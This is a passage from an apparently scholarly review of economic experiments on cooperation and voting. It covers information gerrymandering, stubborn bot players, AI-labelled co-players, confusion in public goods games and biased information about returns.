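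One-sided bots left even the favoured party's members with lower earnings. If that party had won every game that had a winner, its human members would still have earned only about 36 cents on average, roughly half of what players earned with evenly split polls. The bots tilted the vote slightly towards their party but made deadlock much more likely. A party would want them only if it cared more about beating its opponents than about its members' earnings, or if it preferred deadlock to defeat.

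### Does the effect extend to larger networks?

To study larger groups, Stewart and colleagues simulated the game on about 100,000 networks in which a few voters had far more influence than the rest. The simulated voters behaved like the people in the experiment. When the parties were the same size, information gerrymandering shifted the vote by up to 40 percentage points, and it could give a majority to a party half the size of its opponent. The influence gap still predicted the outcome when a fifth of the voters, placed at random, were additional zealots.

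These results depend on people in large networks reacting to polls as they did in four-minute games with 24 players. The simulated voters also keep the same habits, whereas people might learn to distrust their polls or hold out for longer. In the model in *The dynamics of strategic voting* (2024), voters instead copy strategies that would have earned them more, so their willingness to compromise can change.

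Bara and colleagues used the same behavioural probabilities to simulate elections with 20 voters each and test whether the influence gap predicts outcomes in networks made up of communities. They started with separate groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else, then rewired some of the connections at random. They also varied homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who share their opinion.

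When the parties were the same size, the influence gap barely predicted the result, with a correlation below 0.3. When party sizes varied, it predicted the result well, but counting each party's initial supporters worked better at almost every level of homophily and rewiring. The initial count alone explained 88 percent of the variation in the final vote, and the influence gap alone explained 84 percent. Together they explained 90 percent, so the influence gap added only two percentage points to what the count explained.

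Before any rewiring, if the parties are equally large and the communities are separate, the influence gap is the share of communities with a red majority minus the share with a blue majority, regardless of how large each majority is. With one red-majority community and two blue-majority ones, the gap is −1/3. When people mostly know others who agree with them, their polls give them little reason to switch, so the final vote stays close to the initial count.

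Bara and colleagues' simulations are compatible with the experiment. Stewart and colleagues built networks to have a gap of 0.5, while Bara and colleagues generated networks at random and tested how well the gap predicted the outcome. A well-designed network can therefore bias a decision even if most random networks do so only weakly. But the simulations count against the broader claim that who sees whom usually matters more than how many people support each side.

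Some changes to a network don't affect agreement. *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 people had five minutes to agree on red or blue, and earned a bonus only if everyone chose the same colour. Each group was split into two tightly connected factions, each with a leader. The experimenters tried four distances between the leaders and three levels of noise, with 18 groups for each combination. Moving the leaders closer together did not help the groups agree. Unlike the polls in the voter game, this change left most people seeing mainly their own faction.

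Stewart and colleagues also looked for influence gaps in real politics. They treated lawmakers who sponsored bills together as influencing one another, and found significant differences between governing and non-governing parties in six of eight European legislative chambers. In the US Congress, Democrats had been exposed mostly to their own side since the 1970s, while Republicans reached a similar level only after 1994. Online, the gap favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and on Twitter in 2010, and Democrats in news consumption in 2016. These gaps were as large as those that shifted votes by more than 10 percentage points in the model and experiments. But measuring a gap does not show that it changed any decision, and lawmakers may sponsor a bill together because they already agree.

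More recent work measures exposure directly. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports 567 week-long experiments in which automated accounts watched partisan videos and then recorded what the platform recommended. Such audits can show what a user is likely to see, but not whether seeing it makes her more or less willing to compromise.

### Partial truth compared with lies

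The voter game shows that decisions can become biased without false statements, but it cannot show that the network matters more than falsehood. Stewart and colleagues never gave players false polls, and the bots voted as they said they would, so the experiment has no measure of the effect of lying to compare with the seven-point shift in the vote.

The players knew that their polls were samples, but not that some people's samples systematically favoured one party. In *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, selected examples lost their effect once players knew the selection rule. A player who knows that four of the six people in her poll come from the other party can likewise work out that a four-to-two split is no evidence that her party is losing. Telling players the party of everyone in their polls would test whether information gerrymandering still works when they have this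 information.

Lies and network position can also reinforce each other. *When Networks Mislead* (2025) simulates an election in which independent voters pass on honest signals and partisans send biased ones. Random errors tend to cancel out as voters share what they know, but the partisans' bias does not. A partisan surrounded by independents receives enough honest signals to keep her beliefs fairly accurate, but if she is surrounded by members of her own party, their biased signals dominate and her beliefs become badly distorted. The damage from a lie therefore depends on who else the recipient hears from, so it makes little sense to rank the two causes separately. These voters are simulated, and we don't yet know whether people would discount their own party's signals the way senders in the gossip experiments discounted their rivals' messages.

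The voter game leaves out other features of real political disagreement. The experimenters assigned people to their parties, the colours stood for no policies, and nobody could argue with an opponent. Players also could not choose whom to see, whereas people outside the laboratory often pick their own sources. Someone with strong convictions who expects to lose may give way less than 40 percent of the time, and a skewed poll would then gain her opponents fewer votes.

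### Political hostility as a separate cause

People may also cooperate less with political opponents simply because they are opponents, even if nothing distorts their view of the group. Dimant (2021) studied this in *Hate Trumps Love* with a two-player public goods game. Each player had $10, and each dollar contributed returned 75 cents to both players. Before playing, participants said whether they loved or hated Donald Trump, and most then learned their partner's opinion. They played once, with no feedback before deciding.

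Among 375 people who knew their partner's opinions, those whose partner disagreed with them contributed about 51 percent of their money, and those whose partner agreed contributed about 13 percentage points more. Trump's opponents accounted for most of the difference. They contributed 66 percent when paired with one another and 49 percent when paired with his supporters. Supporters contributed 62 percent when paired with one another and 55 percent when paired with opponents, not a significant difference.

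Dimant attributes the gap to pessimistic expectations rather than unwillingness to cooperate. Participants expected opposed partners to contribute less. But when they stated how much they would give for each amount their partner might contribute, the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders were similar whoever the partner was. The differences in the share of conditional cooperators fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 among Trump's opponents and 0.09 among his supporters), so a small difference in willingness is still possible.

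How close people felt to their partner may also matter. Among people who felt equally close to their partners, agreeing about Trump raised contributions by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Dimant did not randomly assign closeness or expectations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The expectations were also at least partly accurate, since political opponents did give each other less. They may have done so because each expected little from the other, as in the groups that saw only their lowest contribution.

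Dimant found that people who disagreed about Trump expected less from each other, and contributed less, than people who agreed. This held in one version where Dimant truthfully told participants that many earlier players had cooperated even with people who disagreed with them about Trump, and in another where the computer preselected cooperative choices.

Participants' opinions of Joe Biden produced the same pattern, so it is not specific to Trump. Contributions did not depend on whether participants shared a preference between the painters Klee and Kandinsky, or on their attitudes to sport. The painter result helps to distinguish the effect of the network from that of hostility between groups. If a trivial label does not make people less cooperative, dislike of the other colour is unlikely to explain the result of the voter game, although the two games have different incentives.

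Robbett and Matthews (2021), in *Polarization and Group Cooperation*, found that political differences did less harm when people played repeatedly. Just before the 2020 US elections, 456 Democrats and Republicans played ten rounds in groups of three and saw each member's contribution after every round. Without punishment, single-party groups contributed about 43 percent more than mixed groups in the second half of the game. This gap arose because people contributed more when they knew that everyone in their group shared a party. Mixed groups contributed about as much as groups whose members did not know one another's party, so knowing that a group was mixed did no measurable harm.

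Dimant attributes the difference to hostility towards opponents, while Robbett and Matthews attribute it to a benefit of being among one's own side. They disagree partly about which baseline to use. Dimant compared political partners mainly with partners who had told each other about their taste in paintings. When the partner's view of Trump was hidden, Trump's opponents gave 58 percent, about 8 points less than to someone who agreed with them and 10 points more than to someone who disagreed. The two experiments also gave people different information, since Robbett and Matthews' players could observe how their political opponents behaved and correct their expectations.

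When players could punish one another, single-party groups no longer contributed significantly more than mixed groups. Democrats punished Republicans more often than they punished people whose party they did not know, and people in mixed groups raised their contributions less after punishment. Mixed groups with punishment contributed about as much as single-party groups without it, but they reached only 65 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, while the single-party groups reached 85 percent.

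Hostility could still make a skewed network more harmful. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people who dislike the other party may come to prefer deadlock to losing. Such people would vote for their own side whatever their polls showed, as the bots did, and changing whom they saw would not persuade them to compromise.

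## Do people respond to an unyielding co-player as a person or as evidence?

In the voter game, bots that never switched sides influenced people through the polls. In a social dilemma, an unyielding player can also affect people directly, because her choices make them richer or poorer. Someone who always cooperates may convince a co-player that cooperation is normal, but the co-player may also feel that taking advantage of her would be wrong.

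If people respond to a stubborn player only as evidence, a machine that makes the same choices should have the same effect. If they respond to the player as a person, the effect should disappear once they learn that the player is a machine.

This test is hard to interpret because a choice can be evidence about more than one thing. A player who knows that her opponent always cooperates can predict what that opponent will do, whether it is a person or a program, but she can learn something about how people usually behave only from a person's choice. If the effect disappears when the opponent is labelled a machine, she may have cared about the person, or she may not treat a machine's choice as evidence about people.

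### Opponents who always cooperate

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, ran this test with students in Kunming, China. They recruited 964 people across all their experiments. Players met a new anonymous opponent in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody could build a reputation or repay an earlier favour. If both players cooperated, each got 2 units, and if both defected, they got nothing. A defector who met a cooperator gained 4 units, and the cooperator lost 2.

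The zealots in these experiments were computer programs that always cooperated. A player who cooperated with a zealot earned 2 units instead of 4, and the zealot gained 2 units instead of losing 2.

In the main experiment, 122 students played 90 rounds, going through each of three treatments twice. In one treatment they played one another. In another they met only zealots, without being told, though they saw each opponent's choice after the round. In the third, they read on the screen that their opponent was a player who always cooperated. A separate group of 120 students, who were told on screen that their opponent was a bot that always cooperated and could not receive any money from them, played 15 rounds.

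| Opponents | Average cooperation | First round | Last round | Average with lower benefit from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 14.3% | 27% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Undisclosed zealots | 31.3% | 22% | 31% | 24.2% |
| Zealots disclosed as players | 32.8% | 30% | 33% | 27.2% |
| Zealots disclosed as bots that gain nothing | 17.3% | 18% | 18% | 11.0% |

The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with another 242 students, in which a cooperator gave her opponent 2 units instead of 3. In both versions, zealots at least doubled cooperation when players thought they were people. Cooperation with known bots was significantly lower than with either kind of zealot and did not differ significantly from cooperation among students.

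In the main experiment, the zealots did not significantly raise cooperation in the first round. They mostly prevented the decline that occurred when students played one another. Undisclosed zealots could only work this way, because players had to discover from experience that their opponents kept cooperating.

Shen and colleagues argue that if beliefs drove cooperation, disclosed zealots should have had a larger effect than undisclosed ones. But after a few rounds, players in the undisclosed treatment had seen only cooperation. They may have been nearly as confident that their next opponent would cooperate as players who knew for certain, so similar averages in the two treatments are weak evidence against an effect of beliefs.

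Most players still took advantage of the zealots. Even players whom a questionnaire classed as prosocial cooperated with disclosed zealots only 48 percent of the time, though this was more than the 19 percent with other students. A player who wanted only to match the zealots' behaviour would have cooperated with them every time.

### Zealots among ordinary players

Another 480 students played in sessions where only some opponents were zealots. They went through two treatments, one that identified the zealots on screen and one that did not. These sessions help show whether zealots change people's view of others in general.

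| Share of opponents who were zealots | Cooperation when zealots were undisclosed | Cooperation with identified zealots | Cooperation with ordinary players when zealots were identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 25.2% | 19.1% |

Players cooperated significantly more with identified zealots than with ordinary opponents, whatever the share of zealots. If the zealots had influenced players mainly by suggesting that people in general cooperate, players should have cooperated more with ordinary opponents too. When a quarter of opponents were zealots, players cooperated with ordinary opponents 13.3 percent of the time, no more than students did in the main experiment without zealots. This rate was higher in sessions with more zealots, but those sessions involved different students, so the increase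 is only suggestive.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a minority of zealots can increase cooperation, especially if others know who they are. On these figures, when there were few zealots, almost all of the increase came from people cooperating more with the zealots themselves. An organisation that planted a few visible cooperators might therefore find that people treated only those cooperators better.

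Undisclosed zealots significantly reduced cooperation when they made up a quarter of opponents. This is odd if people follow the evidence, because these players saw about a third of their opponents cooperate, compared with one in seven in the games without zealots. But different groups of students played the games with and without zealots, and they went through different sequences of treatments, which may explain the reduction.

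Among the four groups with some undisclosed zealots, cooperation rose with the number of zealots. As the share of opponents who cooperated, counting both zealots and students, rose from about 33 to 80 percent, players' own cooperation rose from 11 to 21 percent, or roughly one percentage point for every five. This response is much weaker than the slopes of 0.4 to 0.6 in public goods games with accurate information, although the games are too different for a close comparison.

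### What the bot label changed

In the treatment with known bots, players learned both that their opponent was a machine and that nobody would receive the money they gave up. A person who cares about others has no reason to cooperate in that case, even if she would treat a machine exactly like a person when someone's earnings were at stake. A treatment in which the bots' earnings went to a real person would separate the effect of playing against a machine from the effect of nobody receiving the money.

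The bot group was also a separate sample, and its median prosociality score was lower (15.2, compared with 22.5 in the main group). This would normally suggest that the people facing the bots were less generous to begin with, and that the label explained less of the fall in cooperation than it seemed to.

The two groups answered different questionnaires after playing. The main group divided money between themselves and another participant, while the bot group divided it between themselves and a bot that would receive nothing. Equally generous people would probably score lower on the second version, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the groups differed in generosity or how much such a difference might have contributed to the results. Comparing only the prosocial members of each group is also unreliable, because the two questionnaires may have classified different kinds of people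 as prosocial.

Shen and colleagues report assigning students to sessions at random, but the bot sessions took place about a month after the main ones, and five months after them in the repetition with the lower benefit. In that repetition, about three-quarters of the bot group were women, compared with half of the main group, and with known bots, women cooperated less than men. These differences make the repetition less convincing than its similar percentages suggest.

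The shorter game is unlikely to explain the low cooperation with bots. When playing other students was the first treatment in a session, about 21 percent cooperated, and this rate fell later in the session. A group that had just started should therefore have cooperated more than one that had been playing for longer. Cooperation with disclosed zealots did not depend on when that treatment came in the session.

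### Who chooses and who benefits

An experiment in Prague separated these influences more carefully. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022), 191 students filled in four versions of a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used. The versions differed in what the numbers meant and who had chosen them. The students were in groups of four, each with 10 units and a return of 0.75.

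| What the number in the table described | Response slope |
|---|---|
| What the other members had chosen to give | 0.495 |
| What the other members gave, copied from the choices of people outside the group | 0.492 |
| What the other members gave, chosen at random by a computer | 0.440 |
| Random numbers unrelated to what anyone gave | 0.322 |

Whether the other members had chosen their own contributions made almost no difference. When no person chose the contributions, the slope fell only slightly (p = 0.082). It fell more when the numbers no longer represented real contributions and so no longer affected anyone's earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this larger fall to inequality aversion, the wish to avoid earning much more or less than others.

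In all of these versions, the other members were people who kept their earnings. Removing human choice while keeping human beneficiaries changed little. When Shen and colleagues removed both, the effect of zealots disappeared. This suggests that their players cared more about whether somebody would benefit than about whether a person had made the opponent's decision. This inference is indirect, because one experiment used contribution tables and the other used repeated choices against new opponents.

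The result also conflicts with Bardsley and Sausgruber's earlier work, which attributed about two-thirds of the effect to reciprocity and one-third to conformism. Katuščák and Miklánek argue that the earlier design understated conformism, because everyone in a player's group had also seen the second group's contributions. If her own group then gave a different amount, she might have assumed they had a good reason and followed them.

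The last figure is the most surprising, because students gave more when a random number was higher, even though the instructions said it had nothing to do with anyone's contribution. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to move towards a number one has just seen. They repeated the experiment with 120 new students who each saw only one version, with clearer instructions and a quiz. The slope for random numbers was still 0.282, compared with 0.475 for real contributions. Among students who answered every quiz question correctly, the slopes were 0.243 and 0.542.

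### Generosity or confusion

These results bear on a long dispute over why people contribute at all. One account is that people have prosocial preferences, so they care about others or about fairness and contribute less when others give too little. The other is that people are confused learners who want to make money but misunderstand the game, and contribute less as they learn that contributing loses them money. Both accounts predict that contributions will fall over repeated rounds.

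A player usually sees both what the others gave and what she earned, so it is hard to tell which she reacts to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two. At the University of Lausanne, 616 people played nine rounds of the standard four-player game with a return of 0.4. Some groups saw only the others' contributions, some only their own earnings, some both and some neither.

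Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points of the endowment per round (from 49 to 18 percent) when players saw only their earnings, and by 1.9 points per round (from 47 to 29 percent) when they saw only what others gave. The decline was also significantly faster when players saw both than when they saw only what others gave. A player who understood the game could have calculated her earnings from the others' contributions, so the extra information should not have mattered to her.

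Before the game, 82 percent of participants also contributed when their co-players were computers making random choices, which lost them money. Their average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment. When asked whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what others give, only a quarter correctly answered no.

This is good evidence that many players do not understand the game, but weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin found that contributions did not fall significantly faster when players saw others' contributions than when they saw nothing. But when players match one another, they can respond strongly while the group's average hardly changes. Also, only 21 groups saw nothing, and the estimate is consistent with contributions falling up to 2.2 points per round faster when players saw what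 others gave.

Giving to computers need not come from confusion either. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected 16 percent more against a roulette wheel. They knew nothing about how the computer made its choices, and may have treated it as an opponent that could learn. This explanation fits the Lausanne result less well, because Burton-Chellew and Guérin told their participants that the computers played at random.

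If confusion explains cooperation, explaining the game should reduce cooperation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, in groups of three with a return of 0.5. Half read standard instructions. The other half also read that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever their group members did, that the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything, and that someone who gave more than the rest of the group would end up with less.

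The explanation made no significant difference. Conditional cooperators made up 67 percent of those who read it and 60 percent of the others, and the average response slopes were 0.55 and 0.50. In ten further rounds, students who had read the explanation gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 units, and the others gave 9.1.

Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation. Their experiment supports this more strongly for the slopes than for the amounts. With so few groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 units or more in average contributions over the ten rounds, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The explanation did not significantly improve scores on a quiz about the game, perhaps because most students already understood the game or because the extra paragraph taught them little.

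Two later papers disagree about what counts as understanding a public goods game. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and found that they contributed significantly more with humans than with computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) report in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that no more than 4 percent of these participants failed a question about how much to give when the others gave a certain amount. But in the second of the two experiments, 74 percent gave the wrong answer when asked more generally whether the best contribution depends on what others give.

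Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others' choices in the same round. Such a player can do the arithmetic when the others' total is fixed and still misunderstand the game. Wang and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Shen and colleagues think neither account is enough, and their results support this. Confusion alone cannot explain why players treated zealots differently depending on whether anyone would benefit. But players still cooperated 17 percent of the time when cooperating cost them money and helped nobody, so some of the cooperation with disclosed zealots may have come from the same mistake or habit.

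How to interpret the experiments on distorted information depends on which account is right. If people are conditional cooperators who understand the game, a false report harms cooperation by making others look selfish, and a credible correction should repair most of the damage. If they are confused, they may treat others' contributions as a hint about how to earn more. A false report of high giving then misleads them about their own interests, and teaching them the payoffs should weaken the report's effect.

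Anchoring would make distorted reports harder to correct. A false report of 3 units instead of 14 would cut an average believing reader's contribution by about 4.7 units. In Prague, the slope for meaningless numbers was between 45 and 65 percent of the slope for real contributions. If the same shares applied here, the contribution would still fall by 2 or 3 units even if the reader knew that the figure meant nothing. Similarly, the donors followed comments from someone who knew no more than they did. But a table that asks for a separate answer to every number may encourage people to vary their answers, so a single report on a screen could have a smaller effect.

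The Lausanne result also matters for experiments on inflated feedback. An experimenter who inflates reports of the others' contributions also has to hide players' earnings, or players could see that the two figures don't match. Hiding earnings alone slows the decline in contributions, so a fair comparison needs groups that get accurate reports but also cannot see their earnings.

### An AI label in a group

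Shen's players faced one opponent at a time and saw what it did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested the effect of labelling a player as a machine in groups where players saw only the total contribution and their own earnings, not what each member gave. Three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game with 100 tokens each and a return of 0.375. The experimenters told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. The bot either always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players did not know which strategy it used.

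The label made no detectable difference to contributions among the 236 participants in the final sample. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more when they or the others had given more in the previous round, and the slope for the others' contributions was 0.14. The label also did not affect choices in a later prisoner's dilemma or opinions about how much people ought to give. About 19 percent of participants doubted what they had heard about the group's composition, but excluding them did not change the main result.

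This need not contradict Shen's finding that people stop cooperating with a known bot. Shen's players knew that nobody would benefit from their cooperation, while each token contributed in the group game also paid 0.375 tokens to each of two other people, so even someone who cared nothing for the AI had most of the usual reasons to contribute. Mutzner and colleagues likewise suggest that a human majority may protect cooperation, and cite earlier work in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

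Players also did not know the AI's strategy or what it had given, so they could not reward it, punish it or disregard its contributions. Even people who respond very differently to humans and machines might therefore behave the same way whether the co-player was labelled a human or an AI.

The small response slope would have hidden such a difference anyway. Suppose the other two people give 41 tokens each, about the typical amount, and a player ignores the AI. If the AI gives 100, she responds to an average of 41 instead of 61, which lowers her next contribution by less than 3 tokens. If it gives nothing, she responds to 41 instead of 27 and gives about 2 tokens more. Either effect is within the 5-token margin, and they nearly cancel out across the AI's strategies.

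The experiment therefore shows that an AI label does little harm when people see only group totals, but not that people treat an AI's contribution as equal to a person's. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to anonymous feedback on the whole group, and recommend comparing this with feedback on individual members. Showing each member's contribution and varying who receives the AI's earnings would test the two most likely reasons why the results differ from Shen's.

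### Players who never cooperate

Shen's zealots all cooperated, so the study doesn't show how a stubborn defector would affect other players. The same game would be poorly suited to testing this, because students playing one another already defected about 86 percent of the time. Replacing an opponent with a stubborn defector would barely change what a player encountered, whereas stubborn cooperators are rare.

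The always-zero bot in Mutzner's groups had more room to lower contributions, since people there gave about 40 percent of their tokens. Yet their contributions largely overlapped with those in groups whose bot gave everything, and were on average slightly higher than those in groups with the matching bot.

This does not mean that a free rider is harmless. Replacing a bot that gives everything with one that gives nothing lowers the average contribution of a player's three co-players by 33 tokens. With a slope of 0.14, that would reduce her next contribution by less than 5 tokens. With about 80 participants per strategy, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. The statistical model also controlled for how much the others had given in the previous round. If that amount included the bot's contribution, as the total on the screen did, the model's estimate left out the main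 way the bot's strategy could have influenced people.

A visible defector might do much more damage. Groups that saw only their lowest contribution, without knowing why, soon gave almost nothing. However, the low contributor there was a person and could change from round to round.

People may also be more forgiving of a machine that defects. In *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, participants given a placebo were less inclined to copy a computer's last move than a human's, and more inclined to cooperate with the computer whatever it did. They may not have seen a computer's defection as a deliberate betrayal, or they may have thought it pointless to punish a partner that could not learn.

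Together with Shen's results, this suggests that labelling a co-player as a machine can weaken both kindness towards a cooperator and retaliation against a defector. A program that openly gave nothing might provoke less retaliation than a person who did the same. But if others could profit from its refusal to contribute, they might blame the person who set it up.

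## Does it matter whether the distortion concerns other people or the value of contributing?

Someone deciding whether to help pay for a flood barrier may be told falsely that her neighbours aren't paying, which makes them look selfish, or that the barrier won't hold, which makes her own contribution look pointless. Either report could stop her from paying.

Reports about other people and reports about the return from contributing should affect different people for different reasons, and believing them can harm a group in different ways. But people rarely react to news about the return as precisely as theory suggests, and doubts about the return easily turn into doubts about other people.

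### What a report about the return changes

In a four-player public goods game with a return of 0.5, a player who contributes one euro loses 50 cents and gives the other three players €1.50 between them. With a return of 0.1, she loses 90 cents and gives them only 30 cents. News about how much the others contributed doesn't change these amounts, so it matters only to someone who wants to reciprocate, imitate or avoid unequal earnings. News about the return should matter to anyone who cares about the others' earnings, even if she would give regardless of what they did. A purely selfish player should ignore both kinds of news, because she loses money by contributing at either return.

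False reports about other people can also become true because players act on them, as happened in the groups that saw only their lowest contribution. The return on the pot stays the same whatever players believe, so experience can correct a false report about it. But players gain that experience only if somebody contributes, so if everyone believes a report that the pot is worthless, they may never find out that it was wrong.

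Finally, inflated feedback about others' contributions can make a group richer if the pot really multiplies its money, whereas exaggerating the return can make the group poorer. If four people put in €10 each because they expect a return of 0.5, and the true return is 0.1, they get back only €16 of their €40.

The distinction is less clear when everyone hears the same report. A player who hears that the return on contributing is low may give less partly because she expects the others to give less too.

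### Choosing between two biased sources

Innocenti and Rohde used the German Internet Panel, an online survey of a random sample of the German population, to study information about the return. In March 2021, 4,187 participants each decided how much of €10 to contribute to a project shared with three others. The return was either 0.5 or 0.1, and participants knew that the chance of the high return was 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on their group. They played once, and the researchers paid 200 of them their earnings from the game.

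About a quarter of the participants knew only these odds. The others could consult one of two sources for free, or neither. The low-biased source always reported "low" when the return was low, but also did so half the time when the return was high. The high-biased source always reported "high" when the return was high, but also did so half the time when the return was low.

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's belief. Suppose 150 of 200 projects have a high return and 50 have a low one. The low-biased source reports "high" for 75 of the high-return projects, and "low" for the other 75 and all 50 low-return projects. Of the 125 projects with a "low" report, 75 have a high return, so a "low" report should lower the believed chance of a high return from 75 percent to 60.

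If μ is the original chance of a high return, a "low" report from the low-biased source lowers that chance to μ / (2 − μ), and a "high" report from the high-biased source raises it to 2μ / (1 + μ).

| Original chance of a high return | After "low" from the low-biased source | After "high" from the high-biased source |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 60% | 86% |

A report of "high" from the low-biased source, or of "low" from the high-biased source, is certain to be correct because it goes against the source's bias.

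Contributing benefits the group on average if the expected return is above 0.25, which requires the chance of a high return to be above 37.5 percent. After a "low" report from the low-biased source, the expected return falls to 0.34 for someone who started with a 75 percent chance of a high return, so they should still consider the project worthwhile. For someone who started at 50 percent, it falls to 0.23, which is too low to justify contributing.

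Bias cannot lower beliefs on average if people correct for it. In the example with 200 projects, the chance rises by 25 percentage points for 75 projects and falls by 15 for the other 125, so the changes cancel out. A source that is biased low gives bad news more often, but its good news changes beliefs by more.

### Why the sources reduced contributions

Participants saw the correct chance after each report, but access to the sources still lowered average contributions from €6.94 to €6.13. The share who gave nothing rose from 6 to 9 percent, and the share who gave everything fell from 35 to 29 percent.

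Eighty-seven percent of the participants who could consult a source did so, and 65 percent of those chose the low-biased one. Their choices did not depend significantly on the odds they had been given. In theory, someone looking for the most useful information should choose the source biased towards the more likely return.

| Source and report | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No source available | €6.94 |
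| Source available but not consulted | €4.45 |
| Low-biased source reported "low" | €5.82 |
| Low-biased source reported "high" | €7.62 |
| High-biased source reported "low" | €5.79 |
| High-biased source reported "high" | €6.79 |

Innocenti and Rohde attribute the decline partly to the popularity of the low-biased source, which they say lowered beliefs on average. But if people update correctly, their beliefs should average out to the original odds whichever source they choose. The contributions suggest that people reacted too strongly to bad news compared with good news. For someone who started at 50 percent, reading "low" from the low-biased source should lower the estimated chance of a high return by 17 percentage points, while reading "high" should raise it by 50. Yet people who read "low" gave €1.12 less than those without a source, and people who read "high" gave only €0.68 more.

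This comparison isn't perfect, because people who consulted a source may have been more generous to begin with. If so, the good news raised their contributions by even less than it seems, and the bad news lowered them by more.

People also paid little attention to the exact odds. Among participants without a source, average contributions did not differ significantly whether the chance of a high return was 25, 50 or 75 percent. The same was true among those who read "low" from the low-biased source, although their chances ranged from 14 to 60 percent. Participants seem to have reacted more to whether the news was good or bad, and whether it was certain, than to the probability on their screens. Correcting for a source's bias may therefore not be enough to undo its influence.

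The 13 percent who consulted neither source gave much less than everyone else. They may have been less generous and uninterested in the information, or they may have used their uncertainty as an excuse to give less. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because participants chose whether to look. But the researchers assigned access to the sources at random, so the experiment does show that access reduced contributions overall.

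### Why people chose the discouraging source

Innocenti and Rohde suggest that, for most participants, choosing the low-biased source reflected generosity rather than a search for an excuse to keep the money. A generous person may want proof that contributing is worthwhile, and only the low-biased source can provide it. Someone who wants to keep her money may prefer the high-biased source, because only that one can prove that contributing is wasteful. On this account, many generous participants gave less because the low-biased source they had chosen usually reported "low".

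Participants whom the researchers classed as selfish were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to consult a source than those who wanted to maximise the group's earnings. Among people who consulted one, the selfish participants were 5 or 6 points more likely to choose the high-biased source. People who had shown more willingness to protect the environment in earlier surveys were less likely to choose it.

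The classification is questionable, however. The "selfish" group included people who said they wanted to give neither more nor less than the others, which sounds more like conditional cooperation. Innocenti and Rohde included them because they gave even less than people who said they wanted to maximise their own earnings. Participants also stated their motives only after contributing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The environmental surveys avoid this problem, but they show only a correlation.

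Lower contributions did not always hurt the group. Innocenti and Rohde scored each decision from 0 to 1 by how close it came to giving everything when the return was high, or nothing when it was low. Access to the sources raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.54, but the improvement was significant only when the return was low. In the 2022 version of the paper, access to the sources raised total earnings by up to 12.4 percent when the return was low and reduced them by up to 5.3 percent when it was high. The published paper repeats these figures only in a footnote, as results from an earlier version.

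### Exaggerating the return to one another

Innocenti and Rohde's participants got their information from a computer, but players who hold information themselves can decide whether to distort it. Cox and Stoddard (2018) studied this with students in Virginia in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*. Groups of three played ten rounds, and in each round every player kept or contributed a token. The return from contributing was 1.1 or 0 with equal probability. In most groups, each player received a private hint that was correct 80 percent of the time.

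When players could not send messages, 78 percent contributed after a hint that the return was high, and 16 percent after a hint that it was low. Their overall contribution rate was 48 percent, not significantly different from the 55 percent in groups without hints. The hints strongly influenced when people contributed but did not measurably change how often they did so overall.

In other groups, players could send one another the message "high" or "low" before contributing. They had an incentive to say "high" whatever the hint, but 98 percent of messages were truthful after a high hint, and 89 percent after a low one. Of the 96 players, 75 told the truth in every round.

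Players also believed one another. In about 84 percent of decisions, they followed the majority among their own hint and the two messages. This is sensible if the messages are honest. A high hint and a low one cancel out because they are equally reliable, so two high hints and one low one leave an 80 percent chance of a high return. The expected return is then 0.88, above the one-third at which contributing benefits a group of three. With two low hints and one high one, the expected return is 0.22, which is below that threshold.

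The reward for lying was small. Suppose a player has a low hint, and the other two tell the truth and follow the majority. Her message changes their decisions only if one of them has a high hint and the other a low one, which happens 32 percent of the time. By saying "high", she then gets both to contribute. This earns her 2.2 tokens if the return is high, but nothing if it is zero. Since there is only a 20 percent chance that her low hint is wrong, her average gain is

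0.20 × 0.32 × 2.2 = 0.14 tokens.

Cox and Stoddard raised this gain from lying in two ways. In some groups, they changed the possible returns to 0.3 and 0.8, so that a liar would profit from the others' contributions even if her low hint was correct. This raised the gain to 0.26 tokens. In other groups, they kept the original returns but made the hints correct only 70 percent of the time, which raised the gain to 0.28. Both changes significantly reduced honesty after low hints. Messages still influenced contributions, but they improved players' decisions less than before.

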